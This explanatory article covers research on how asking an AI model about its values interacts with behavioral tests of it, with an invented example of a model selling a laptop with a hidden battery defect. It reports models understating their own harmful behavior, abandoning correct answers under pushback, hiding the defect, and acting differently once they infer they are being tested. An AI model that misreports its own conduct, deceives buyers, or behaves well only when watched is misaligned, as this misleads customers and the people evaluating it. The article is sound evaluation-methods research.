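# How Asking an AI Model About Its Values Affects Tests of Its Behavior, and the Reverse

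## What can carry over between a value question and a behavioral test

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment based on the text before it. Researchers can study a model's values by asking about them or by giving it a task in which it has to act and observing what it does. The two methods often produce conflicting evidence, and researchers are increasingly trying to measure how large the differences are.

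To measure the gap between a model's stated values and its behavior, a researcher has to measure both, and must decide which to measure first and whether to use one conversation or separate ones. These choices matter because the first measurement can change the second. A model may act more honestly because it has just declared itself honest, or describe its own honesty differently after hiding a defect from a buyer. Most of the experiments that bear directly on this date from 2025 and 2026, and many are reported in preprints, papers posted online before peer review.

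### Pairing a question with a test

Value elicitation means asking a model what it values or what it would do. The model's answer is its self-report. A behavioral test is a task in which the model must act, and its actions show how far it follows a value. To pair the two, a researcher picks one value, writes a question about it and a task in which that value is hard to follow, runs both on the same model, and compares the results.

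In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with their measured behavior, using nine evaluations and twelve model set-ups (three models appear twice, with and without extra reasoning). In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user pushes back, and asked the model to predict that rate for each subject. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, though it did cave in. Across the study, self-reports understated harmful behavior by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

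Other pairings compare rankings. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models choose between abstract values two at a time, which gave a stated ranking of 16 values. The models then chose actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, which gave a second ranking. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a model rates each of ten values as one to encourage, discourage or leave neutral when advising a user in a given scenario, and also writes the advice.

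Asking and testing are harder to separate in practice than by definition. A model that picks an option in a written dilemma is still, in a sense, telling the researcher what it would do, and the choice has no consequences. A test in which the model calls a tool or deals with a customer is closer to action.

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example in which a model is selling a used laptop with a failing battery. If the model discloses the defect, it loses the sale. A researcher asks the model whether it would disclose the defect in such a case, and repeats the question many times, each in a new conversation, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The model says it would disclose in 90% of the runs. The researcher then runs the sale itself many times, again in a new conversation each time, with a buyer who asks about the laptop. The model discloses the defect in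 60% of these runs, a gap of 30 percentage points.

Suppose the researcher had instead asked the question and run the sale in the same conversation, and the model had then disclosed in 85% of the sales. The gap would have shrunk to 5 points without any change to the model.

### What the model reads

The reason is the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. It includes the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, any documents and tool results, and the system prompt, a standing instruction that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude, compares the context to working memory and distinguishes it from the large body of text on which the company trained the model.

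A chat model without a memory feature keeps nothing between conversations. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change while people use it. Within a conversation, it seems to remember earlier messages because software sends their text to it again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the interface through which other programs reach Claude "stateless" because the program has to send the full history of the conversation with every new message. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store a conversation so that the developer need not resend it, but a stored conversation enters the context only when a request refers to it.

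When a researcher asks the used-goods model about disclosure and then starts the sale in the same conversation, the model receives the question, its own answer and the buyer's first message as one text. This is same-context pairing, in which the researcher asks and tests within one conversation, so the model can see the first measurement during the second. In fresh-context pairing, the researcher asks and tests in separate conversations and compares the results for the same model and value. A fresh context is a new conversation that contains nothing from the earlier measurement.

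The developer supplies the conversation history, so it doesn't have to be accurate. Anthropic tells developers that earlier turns in Claude's name do not have to come from Claude. An experimenter can therefore write "Yes, I would disclose it" into the model's turn and continue from there. This lets the experimenter choose what the model appears to have said, but the model never actually said it. The experimenter can also branch a conversation by copying it at a chosen point and continuing the copies differently, one with a sale and another with an unrelated task.

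Two technical details affect how much of the first measurement the model can read. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. According to Anthropic, recent Claude models keep that reasoning in the context by default in later turns, while for most earlier ones the software removes it. A seller model that has promised to disclose can therefore reread its reasons for promising, as well as the promise itself, only if its reasoning was kept. In long conversations, software may also replace the early parts with a summary (called compaction in the documentation). If a behavioral test runs for hours, the original value question may remain only as a line in that summary.

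Text in a model's context can change both what it says about its values and how it behaves. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured what models said and did with an empty context, and again after text had built up. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted its stated belief in 54.7% of cases and its behavior in 40.6%. After web research on political figures, its stated beliefs shifted in only 1.7% of cases and its behavior in 9.9%. A debate is a much stronger intervention than a single earlier question, so these figures are a poor guide to how large an effect one question would have. But they show that self-reports and actions both depend on what the model has just read, and that one can change while the other hardly does.

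### What can still link separate conversations

The first channel is a memory feature, which can carry information from earlier chats into a new one. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. If the researcher deletes the chat containing the value question, a saved memory from it may remain. A temporary chat creates no memories but can use existing ones unless the user chooses the "Unpersonalized" setting before starting. Claude can also search a user's past chats, and Anthropic turns this on by default once the feature reaches an account. According to Anthropic, an incognito chat neither uses Claude's existing memory nor adds to it, so a researcher who has to work in the chat product can use one.

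Files can also carry information from one measurement to the next. According to Anthropic, its coding tool Claude Code loads a file of the user's preferences, CLAUDE.md, at the start of every conversation. If someone saves a note about disclosure there after the value question, every later test begins with that note. The same can happen with any folder that a model can write to during one measurement and read during the next.

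A system prompt can link the two conversations in two ways. The first is carryover, which happens when an experimenter copies the result of the first measurement into the system prompt of the second. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of values as a system prompt before the dilemmas, to see whether its choices would come closer to the ranking. A few models came somewhat closer, many moved further away, and the Claude models consistently did worse. The second way is for both conversations to use the same system prompt, which mentions neither measurement. If that prompt tells the used-goods model to put customers first, it may raise both the 90% and the 60%. The two results then share a cause, but this isn't carryover because neither has influenced the other.

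### Carryover, position and order

Carryover occurs when the content of the first measurement changes the result of the second, as when the model discloses more often because it has just said that it would. A position effect is a change in a measurement's result that comes from its being second, whatever was measured first. Suppose disclosure drops from 60% to 55% when the researcher puts a list of arithmetic problems before the sale. Arithmetic has no bearing on honesty, so the drop probably occurs because the sale comes later in a longer conversation.

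An order effect is any difference in results between the two orders, whether from carryover, position or both. Survey researchers have known about such effects in people for decades. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) describes a Gallup poll of September 1997 that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Clinton got 50% when pollsters asked about him first and 57% when they asked about him second; Gore got 68% first and 60% second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second. The ratings moving toward each other points to carryover, because an effect of position alone should have moved both in the same direction.

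Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested how a language model's first answer affects its second while keeping the second question's position fixed. He inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to a first question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about chess. The two conversations differed in a single token, the unit in which a model reads text, so any difference in the second answer comes from the first answer. This comparison doesn't measure all carryover, because both conversations raise the same topic and the effect of the topic alone cancels out along with the effect of position.

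Carryover can move the second result toward the first (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). Suppose the model discloses in 60% of sales in a fresh context, and that when asked beforehand, it says in 90% of runs that it would disclose. Leaving aside any position effect, disclosing in 75% of the sales that follow the question would be assimilation, and disclosing in 50% would be contrast.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives examples of both assimilation and contrast effects in people. In November 2008, the center asked whether Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama and whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. When each question was asked first, 66% said yes about the Republicans and 82% about the Democrats. When each was asked second, the figures were 81% and 71%, so each moved most of the way to the other's starting figure. In a contrast effect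 from October 2003, 37% of Americans favored legal agreements that would give same-sex couples the rights of married ones, but 45% did among people who had just answered a question about same-sex marriage itself. Answers to the marriage question did not change significantly with the order, so one question can affect another without being affected in return.

### The four measurements

A researcher who runs the used-goods question and the used-goods sale in both orders, within one conversation each time, ends up with four results.

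| | In first position | In second position |
|---|---|---|
| Value question | Asked first: 90% say they would disclose | Asked second: the self-report after a sale |
| Behavioral test | Tested first: 60% disclose | Tested second: the sale after a self-report |

The first measurement in a conversation is free of carryover because the model has seen nothing from the other one. Fresh-context pairing gives the same two figures, provided that the system prompt is the same and no memory feature or file connects the conversations. The second measurement is open to carryover and position effects. When the question comes first, the 90% self-report is free of carryover, but the question may have altered the sale. When the test comes first, the 60% test result is free of carryover, but the sale may have altered the self-report. Counterbalancing means running both orders equally often and comparing or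 averaging the results.

The two figures in the second column may differ from their neighbors for several reasons, such as a pull toward consistency or the question's mention of honesty. They may also match because the model's behavior barely varies to begin with. Kang tested one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on pairs of yes/no questions and found its answers close to deterministic for 17 of 18 pairs when he asked for its direct judgment. Similarly, if a seller model disclosed in every fresh run, a promise could not make it disclose more often.

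A value question counts as "asked first" only if it is also the first question in the conversation. If a researcher asks a model ten value questions in a single chat, earlier answers could influence the last nine, even without a behavioral test.

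## What experiments on people found about asking first and acting first

Most hypotheses about carryover in language models come from social psychology. Since the 1950s, experimenters have asked people about an action before or after they perform it, and looked for a change in whichever came second. People remember questions they have heard and can't be given a fresh context, so experimenters randomly assign them to groups. They put the question or the task first for one group, leave it out for another, and compare the groups' averages.

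These studies measure different things, from votes to opinions about tuition fees. To put the results on one scale, psychologists divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. They call the result *d*, or *g* after a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### Asking people what they will do

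In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman reported an experiment in which he asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) reports that 49% predicted they would. When the request came later, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not. The predictions were far higher than the rate at which people agree without first being asked to predict, but Sherman called such errors "self-erasing" because making a prediction brought people's behavior much closer to it.

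Predicting their own behavior also made people less likely to do something socially undesirable. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016) report in *The question-behaviour effect* that 40% of Sherman's predictors went through with one such behavior, compared with 68% of the people who made no prediction. Psychologists now use "question-behavior effect" for any influence that a question about a behavior has on whether people later do it.

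Greenwald and colleagues tried the technique on American students before the presidential election of November 1984. Callers first asked every student factual questions, such as where the polling place was. They then drew a slip of paper to decide whether to also ask the student to predict whether they would vote. Because both groups had just been talking about voting, comparing them isolates the effect of the prediction better than a comparison with people who received no call. But callers also asked students who said yes for their most important reason, and giving a reason may have an effect of its own.

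The first experiment had 62 students who had not yet registered to vote. Excluding students whose registration elsewhere could not be verified, 21% of those asked to predict whether they would register did so, compared with 9% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant in so small a sample. In the second experiment, callers reached 60 registered students on the evening before the election. All 32 who were asked for a prediction said they would vote. Again excluding unverified cases, 87% of them did, compared with 62% of the others. This difference was significant at the usual 5% level, but Greenwald and colleagues noted that it was no longer significant after a standard correction for small samples.

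Later studies did not clearly reproduce the voting result. In 2003, Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich published a replication with a larger sample and found no increase in turnout. David Nickerson and Todd Rogers then ran a much larger test, with more than 287,000 registered voters, during Pennsylvania's 2008 Democratic primary. Asking people only whether they intended to vote had no clear effect. When callers also asked what time people would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand, turnout rose by about four percentage points among those reached.

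Across other behaviors, the effect is small but fairly consistent. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found an average *d* of 0.24. Wilding and colleagues combined 94 tests, including questions about past behavior, and found a *g* of 0.14. They also list estimates of 0.28 from a broad review and 0.09 from a review limited to health behaviors.

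These averages may still be too high, because researchers may be less likely to publish tests that found no effect. Wilding and colleagues also found smaller effects in studies with a low risk of bias, where fewer things other than the question could explain the difference. An effect of 0.14 is modest. By a rough conversion, it would raise the used-laptop seller's disclosure rate from 60% to about 66%, and an effect of 0.24 would raise it to about 70%. Sherman found a much larger increase, from 4% to 31%.

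The type of question seems to matter. Wood and colleagues found that asking people to predict what they would do had a larger effect (0.29) than asking only what they intended to do (0.12). Effects were also larger for behaviors that are easy or socially desirable, and among students. This may help explain why Sherman and Greenwald, who studied socially approved actions, found such large differences.

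It is less clear why asking the question works. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the main explanations, including that a question brings an existing attitude to mind and that people act to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency. But their tests were indirect. The studies had rarely measured discomfort, so Wood and colleagues rated how uneasy participants in each study would probably have felt, and a weak result from such ratings is only weak evidence against that explanation.

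### Whether people follow the norm or their own answer

Sherman's results have two possible explanations. The question may remind people of what they ought to do, or answering it may commit them to what they said. Researchers usually can't tell the two apart, because people asked whether they will do something good tend to say yes.

In an experiment reported in *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), Falk and Zimmermann gave 64 students a survey and then, as a surprise, 15 euros each, any part of which they could donate to charity. For half the students, the survey had asked how much they would donate in such a case. Falk and Zimmermann expected inflated answers, but the answers averaged 4.27 euros, while the students who had not been asked donated an average of 7.63 euros. Those who had been asked went on to donate an average of 5.38 euros, 29% less than the others. (The paper gives the difference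 as 42%, which is how much more the others gave.) Almost two thirds of the students who had been asked donated exactly the amount they had named.

Donations fell toward the students' own low hypothetical answers, which suggests the students were assimilating to those answers. If the question had only reminded them of charity, donations should have risen. The experiment was small, and Falk and Zimmermann could only guess why the hypothetical amounts were so low. Their guess was that giving may have felt more concrete in the real decision, which came with a list of eight well-known charities. Still, the experiment shows why a researcher should record the first answer as well as whether anyone asked for it.

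Asking about a bad behavior can also encourage it. In *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies*, Wilding, Conner and colleagues asked 302 participants about their intentions to eat, or not to eat, healthy or unhealthy snacks. Both kinds of snacking increased. This conflicts with Sherman's finding that a prediction made an undesirable behavior less common, so it remains unclear whether asking about such behaviors encourages or discourages them.

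### A small request before a large one

In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, a technique salespeople had long known as getting a foot in the door. They telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later, they asked whether five or six men could come to their homes for two hours and list all their household products. About 53% of the women who had answered the soap questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who received only the large request.

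A third group had agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller never asked them. About 33% of these women agreed to the visit. With only 36 women in each group, the difference between 33% and 22% could easily be due to chance. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from carrying out the small request, though the experiment is too small to be sure. For a model, the closest parallel to carrying out the small request is a minor honest act early in a conversation, such as correcting a price in the customer's favor, followed by a harder test. Saying "I would disclose it" is more like only agreeing to the request.

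Later experiments produced weaker results. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of research in 1983 and found a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. The technique can work, but its average effect is smaller than the 31-point difference Freedman and Fraser found.

### Changing one's mind after acting

The founding experiment on the reverse order, acting first, is even better known. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. They then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterward, the students rated how enjoyable they had found the tasks, from −5 to +5. The average rating in each group of 20 was −0.45 for students who had told no lie, −0.05 for those paid $20, and +1.35 for those paid $1.

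Festinger explained the result with his theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts and try to relieve the discomfort. A student who lied for $20 could tell himself that he did it for the money, but one who lied for $1 had no such excuse and could feel better by deciding that the tasks had been fairly interesting.

In the 1960s, Daryl Bem argued that the same data could be explained without discomfort. His self-perception theory holds that people often don't know their attitudes directly and infer them from what they do, as an observer would. Someone who hears a man praise a task for $1 will conclude that he probably liked it, but will learn little from the praise if he was paid $20. Bem described the experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess the students' ratings. Their guesses showed the same pattern, even though they had no inconsistency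 of their own to feel bad about. However, this shows only that such an inference could produce the pattern, and the students may still have reached their ratings through discomfort.

Later experiments used an essay instead of a lie, and varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. In the standard version, a student writes arguments for a policy he opposes. He is either told that he is free to refuse (high choice) or just told to begin (low choice). A student who was free to refuse can't use the instruction as an excuse, so his attitude should change more. Psychologists call this design induced compliance, and researchers have since adapted the essay task for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

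For decades, the evidence for a difference between high and low choice looked strong, but it came from small samples. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect (*d* = 2.40) with ten people in each group. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists about 100 earlier experiments of this kind, only three of which averaged more than 50 participants per condition.

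### The large replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated Croyle and Cooper's experiment with improvements in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They fixed the main analyses in advance and recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 remained after exclusions. One group wrote in favor of a policy under high choice, and another did so under low choice. In nearly all the laboratories, the policy was a tuition increase. A third group, also under high choice, wrote about other topics that a university committee might consider. All three groups then rated the policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

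| | Argued for higher fees, high choice | Argued for higher fees, low choice | Wrote about other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude to higher fees afterward (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference. The effect of high over low choice was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so even a small effect in the predicted direction is unlikely. But students who argued for higher fees did become more favorable to them than students who wrote about something else (*d* = 0.26). The results did not vary significantly between laboratories.

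Arguing for higher fees modestly reduced students' opposition, but the average student still clearly opposed them afterward. The students who had written about other topics had also moved up by 0.47 since the earlier survey. Most students had started near the bottom of the scale, with little room to move except up, and all of them had just read that the university was considering the increase. Without the comparison group, a researcher would have reported about twice the effect of the arguments themselves.

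Critics questioned whether the low-choice group had really felt unfree. Its average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so these students may have felt enough choice to experience dissonance, which would hide the difference between the groups. Sleegers and colleagues replied that nine earlier studies had reported results that supported the theory even though their low-choice groups had felt even freer. Other critics reanalyzed the data and found that, among the students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer had changed their minds more. But choice may not have caused this, because students with strong views may both feel less free when arguing against them and be harder to persuade. The replication shows that one of dissonance theory's most widely used experiments doesn't reliably produce its central result, but it doesn't refute the theory, and Sleegers and colleagues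 don't claim that it does.

It is also unclear why writing the essay changed attitudes. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted, whether they had high or low choice. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against Bem's account, which involves no such feelings. But if discomfort had caused the change, students who felt more of it should have moved further toward supporting the fee increase. In the high-choice group, those students were less favorable to it afterward. Perhaps students felt bad about the essay but changed their view for some other reason.

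One possible explanation is self-persuasion. To write the essay, students had to think of reasons for higher fees, and some may have convinced themselves. On this account, an action changes attitudes through the arguments it leads someone to make. An AI model selling a laptop would then change its self-report more if it wrote three paragraphs on why buyers don't need to know about batteries than if it left the battery out of its description.

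### When a good deed makes a worse one easier

The findings so far mostly predict assimilation, but moral licensing predicts contrast, since people feel freer to behave less well after saying or doing something good. In 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some participants blatantly sexist statements about "most women" and others milder versions about "some women". The blatant statements were easy to disagree with, which let people show they weren't sexist. Men who had received them were then more willing to say that a job in a male-dominated industry was better suited to a man. In another experiment, choosing a highly qualified woman in one hiring task had a similar effect on the next judgment.

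The first experiment resembles a value question followed by a test, except that the test was also a judgment on paper. In a closer case from 2009, Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin asked people to write a story about themselves using flattering, unflattering or neutral words, and then invited them to give to charity. Those who used flattering words gave about $1 on average, and those who used neutral words gave $2.71.

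In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to reproduce findings from that line of work and found no licensing effect. The following year, they combined 91 studies of moral licensing with more than 7,000 participants and found an average *d* of 0.31, larger than most estimates of the question-behavior effect. That number is probably inflated, because when Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected statistically for unpublished results in 2019, they got 0.18 with one method and roughly zero with another. Because the results depend so much on the correction method, the evidence does not establish that licensing happens at all in the average study, and it gives little indication of which statements or deeds would cause it.

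### The cost of appearing consistent

Falk and Zimmermann argue that people also want to look consistent to others, because consistency suggests competence and strength of character. They tested this by asking students to estimate how often the letter "e" occurred in two texts, after telling them that both texts contained the same number. In one condition, another participant would see how far apart a student's two estimates were and choose which of two students to hire for a further task. The student chosen would receive a bonus of 10 euros. In the other condition, nobody made such a choice.

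The 64 students who hoped to be hired gave estimates that differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 for the 72 students in the condition without hiring. Three quarters of the participants who did the hiring picked the more consistent of their two candidates. But consistency indicated skill only in the condition without hiring, where students with similar estimates also tended to be more accurate. Falk and Zimmermann argue that private discomfort can't explain the difference between the conditions, because it would have been present in both.

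In a second experiment, 54 students estimated the number of peas in a bowl and earned more the closer they came to the true number, 3,000. First, 28 of them wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded, while the other 26 only looked at the bowl. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average guess had been 2,615, a useful hint. The students who had committed to an estimate used the hint less. Their final answers were about 512 peas further from the true number on average, and they earned less.

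The pea experiment alone doesn't show that people pay to impress an audience. Falk and Zimmermann didn't include a group that wrote down estimates in private, so students may simply have trusted their estimates more after writing them down. The audience explanation depends on combining this result with the one on counting letters, where being consistent cost the students little or nothing. A follow-up survey of 95 students suggests that opinions can shift in the same way. Of the students asked directly whether they would approve of a murderer spending the rest of his life in prison, 92% said yes, compared with 68% of those who had first said whether everybody deserves a second chance. As in the Gallup poll on Clinton and Gore, asking a related question first changed the answers.

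### The directions these findings predict

In the laptop example, the human findings suggest predictions about what happens when a model states a value before or after making the sale.

| Finding in people | Prediction for the laptop seller | Strength of the human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question-behavior effect | Asked first, it discloses more often | Many studies; a small average effect that shrinks in better-controlled studies |
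| Consistency with one's own answer | Its disclosure rate moves toward whatever it said, even if it said it would stay quiet | A few small experiments from one research team |
| Foot in the door | A small honest act first makes disclosure more likely | Many studies; small and uneven effects |
| Attitude change after acting | After hiding the defect, it describes honesty as less important | One very large replication for writing arguments; none of comparable size for other actions |
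| Effect of free choice | The change is larger if it was free to refuse | Failed in the large replication |
| Moral licensing | After declaring itself honest, it discloses less often | Disputed; close to zero under some corrections |

The most reliable prediction is that people who act first, by arguing for a position, then move somewhat toward it. The question-behavior effect ranks second because, although far more studies have tested it, their quality varies and the famous voting result has largely failed to replicate. Both effects are small, so an experiment that tested each order on a few dozen people would usually miss them.

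If a model says it is honest and then sells the laptop, moral licensing predicts that it will disclose the defect less often, while the question-behavior effect predicts that it will disclose it more often. Either result would match some finding in people, so an experimenter who wants to test one of these ideas on a model has to name the direction in advance. It would also help to include a case where the first answer is bad. If a model says that it would hide the defect and then hides it more often, the question can't merely have reminded it of honesty.

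## Four accounts of why the first measurement would change the second

A language model could show the same patterns as people for different reasons. Suppose the used-laptop seller discloses the defect in 60% of sales in a fresh context, but in 75% after a researcher asks whether it would disclose and it says yes. On the self-consistency account, the model treats that answer as its own and keeps to it. On the context-conditioning account, any statement in favor of disclosure makes disclosure more likely, whoever wrote it. On the test-recognition account, the question reveals to the model that someone is checking its honesty. If the weak-transfer account is right, such a rise will usually be small or absent, because what a model says about its values and what it does in a task have largely separate causes.

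### Self-consistency

The best evidence for self-consistency comes from factual questions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then let it change its answer. In some conditions the model could see its first answer, and in others the experimenters replaced it with "xx". They also either gave the model advice, in the form of the answer and accuracy of a fictitious second language model, or withheld that answer. Gemma changed its mind in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Without this advice, it never changed an answer it could see. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

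Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was only copying the answer it saw. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes wrote the wrong answer into its turn. Gemma replaced 74.5% of these wrong answers but changed only 8.8% of its own, so it must have been rereading the question. They also tested whether text in the context outweighs what a model learned in training. They invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt, so that the answer and the facts were both in the context. The difference between visible and hidden answers remained.

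In the last of these checks, they told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The model then moved away from that answer about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has "a drive for self-consistency", and suggest that it uses its earlier answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind that answer. A person who has forgotten their reasons might sensibly do the same. But seeing its own first answer made the model markedly more confident in that answer, even though it had learned nothing new.

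A model could learn such a tendency from its training text. In conversations, interviews and novels, a speaker's later lines usually agree with that speaker's earlier ones. To predict text well, a model has to learn this pattern and keep track of who is speaking, because one speaker's promise is little help in predicting what another will do. Chat software labels each turn as the user's or the model's, so the same habit would make the model's next turn more consistent with its own earlier statements than with the user's.

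Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, make a stronger claim of this kind about GPT-4o. After the model wrote an essay about Vladimir Putin, its ratings of him moved toward the essay's position, and they moved further when the model had supposedly chosen which side to argue. The researchers propose that GPT-4o has absorbed a working equivalent of a self from human language and uses it as a reference point for staying consistent. They call this mimicry and say it doesn't imply consciousness or free will.

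The evidence from Gemma is limited because Kumaran and colleagues asked the same question twice. Repeating an answer about a city is easier than giving up a sale to honor an earlier statement about honesty.

### Context conditioning

A language model predicts each token from everything in the context, where only the markers between turns show who wrote what. If the context contains a paragraph in favor of telling buyers about defects, the model is more likely to produce the kind of text that usually follows such paragraphs. On this account, the seller's promise affects later text the same way as a leaflet on consumer rights pasted into the chat.

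Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, use this argument against the claim that GPT-4o has anything like a self. They point out that all text becomes part of the context, whoever wrote it, and report that GPT-4o's ratings of Putin followed the essay even when the user supplied it. They also object to treating the context window as one hypothesis among several. Any effect of an earlier message on a later one has to pass through the context, so it can always be described as an effect of context.

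That objection is correct, but it also makes context conditioning hard to test. If the account means only that earlier text affects later text, no experiment on carryover could refute it, and it doesn't predict the direction of the effect. (Armstrong found that an inserted "Yes" often made a model less likely to say yes to the next question.) The account is testable only in a strict form, in which the same words have the same effect whoever wrote them. Showing Gemma an answer credited to another model had no effect, which is evidence against the strict form, at least for factual questions. User-written essays also shift ratings, which is evidence against the opposite extreme, in which only a model's own words matter.

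Calling a model a text predictor doesn't settle whether it has something like a self, either. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that people who dismiss language models as "just next-token predictors" rarely specify which capacities the models lack or show that they lack them. The self-consistency account only requires a model to keep track of what a speaker has said, and predicting that speaker's next words may require the same thing.

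### Test recognition

In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne described how participants in an experiment try to work out what it is about and often act as they think the experimenter would like. Orne called the cues that reveal an experiment's purpose its demand characteristics. A student who has just answered five questions about racial prejudice, for example, will probably guess why the next task is to choose between two job applicants.

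A value question can do the same for a model. If a researcher asks whether the model would tell a buyer about a hidden defect and then presents a buyer and a laptop with a hidden defect, the purpose is easy to guess. Models train on text that includes exams, questionnaires and reports of psychology experiments, so their training data contains this pattern. They may also be inclined to act on the guess. Developers commonly use human feedback to train chat models to produce replies that people rate highly, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this may make models too deferential to other people's views.

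GPT-4o might infer that someone who requests a favorable essay about Putin likes him, and rate him highly to please that person. To guard against such demand characteristics, Lehr and colleagues told the model that the ratings were an "unrelated task" and asked for its true perceptions. This may not have worked, because telling a model to ignore an essay also reveals that the researchers think the essay could affect the ratings.

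On this account, the question matters much more than the model's answer. The direction of the effect depends on what the model infers the researcher wants. A model acting as a seller should disclose more often if it infers that its honesty is being tested, but might disclose less if it treats the exchange as a role-play about a ruthless dealer.

The sale may also look like a test even without the value question, because a laptop with a known defect and a buyer who asks vaguely about its condition could seem contrived. If the model already suspects a test in a fresh context, the value question adds no further suspicion, and the 60% figure is higher than the rate at which the model would disclose the defect to real customers. Comparing the two conditions would then show no carryover, even though test recognition affected both.

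A question can also increase disclosure by bringing up honesty, apart from any effect of revealing a test. This is the reminder effect proposed for people, and for a model it is a case of context conditioning. It is difficult to separate from the effect of revealing a test because any question about honesty both brings up the topic and suggests a test. One option is to raise the topic in a way that doesn't look like a test, for instance by having the user mention a news story about an honest car dealer.

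### Weak transfer

Much of the evidence in the earlier sections could suggest that asking a model about a value has little effect on a test of it. Models often misdescribe their own behavior, as Blandfort and Pawar found, and text that changes what a model does may hardly change what it says, so its words and actions may have very different causes.

Next-token prediction could produce this separation too. People writing about their own honesty mostly say they are honest, but many people leave out a product's faults when they write to sell it. A model that imitates both kinds of writing well will promise openness in an interview and leave out a battery's faults in a sales chat, and neither text will have much influence on the other. Later training could preserve the difference if developers reward good answers about values and good task performance in separate exercises.

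*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) is a distant parallel. The researchers told seven models to write arguments for wrong answers to exam questions. In fresh conversations, they showed each model these arguments after it had answered the same questions correctly. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 41.3% of the arguments, the highest rate of the seven, but gave up its correct answer in 97.5% of the later tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 almost never refused and gave up its answer in 26.9%. A model's refusal to argue for a wrong answer was therefore a poor guide to whether it would resist one. But the study compares two behaviors in separate conversations, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model could read its refusal before the test.

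Weak transfer is also the easiest account to support by accident, because a real effect of the question can go unnoticed when there are too few sales. An increase from 60% to 66%, about the size of the smaller average effect in people, would take roughly 1,000 sales in each condition to detect reliably by the usual calculation. Finding no difference in a few dozen sales is compatible with all four accounts.

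### Where the accounts can hold together

Self-consistency and context conditioning compete only if context conditioning takes its strict form. Otherwise, self-consistency describes one way that context matters, in which text in the model's own turns has an additional effect because the model has learned that speakers tend to agree with themselves. Everything Cummins and colleagues say about the context window could be true, and authorship could still make a difference.

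Test recognition can add to either of them. The question may alert the seller that its honesty is being checked, and its "yes" may then commit it further. Test recognition may also shape the first measurement. The model may say yes because it has guessed what the researcher hopes to hear, and then make the later disclosure out of self-consistency.

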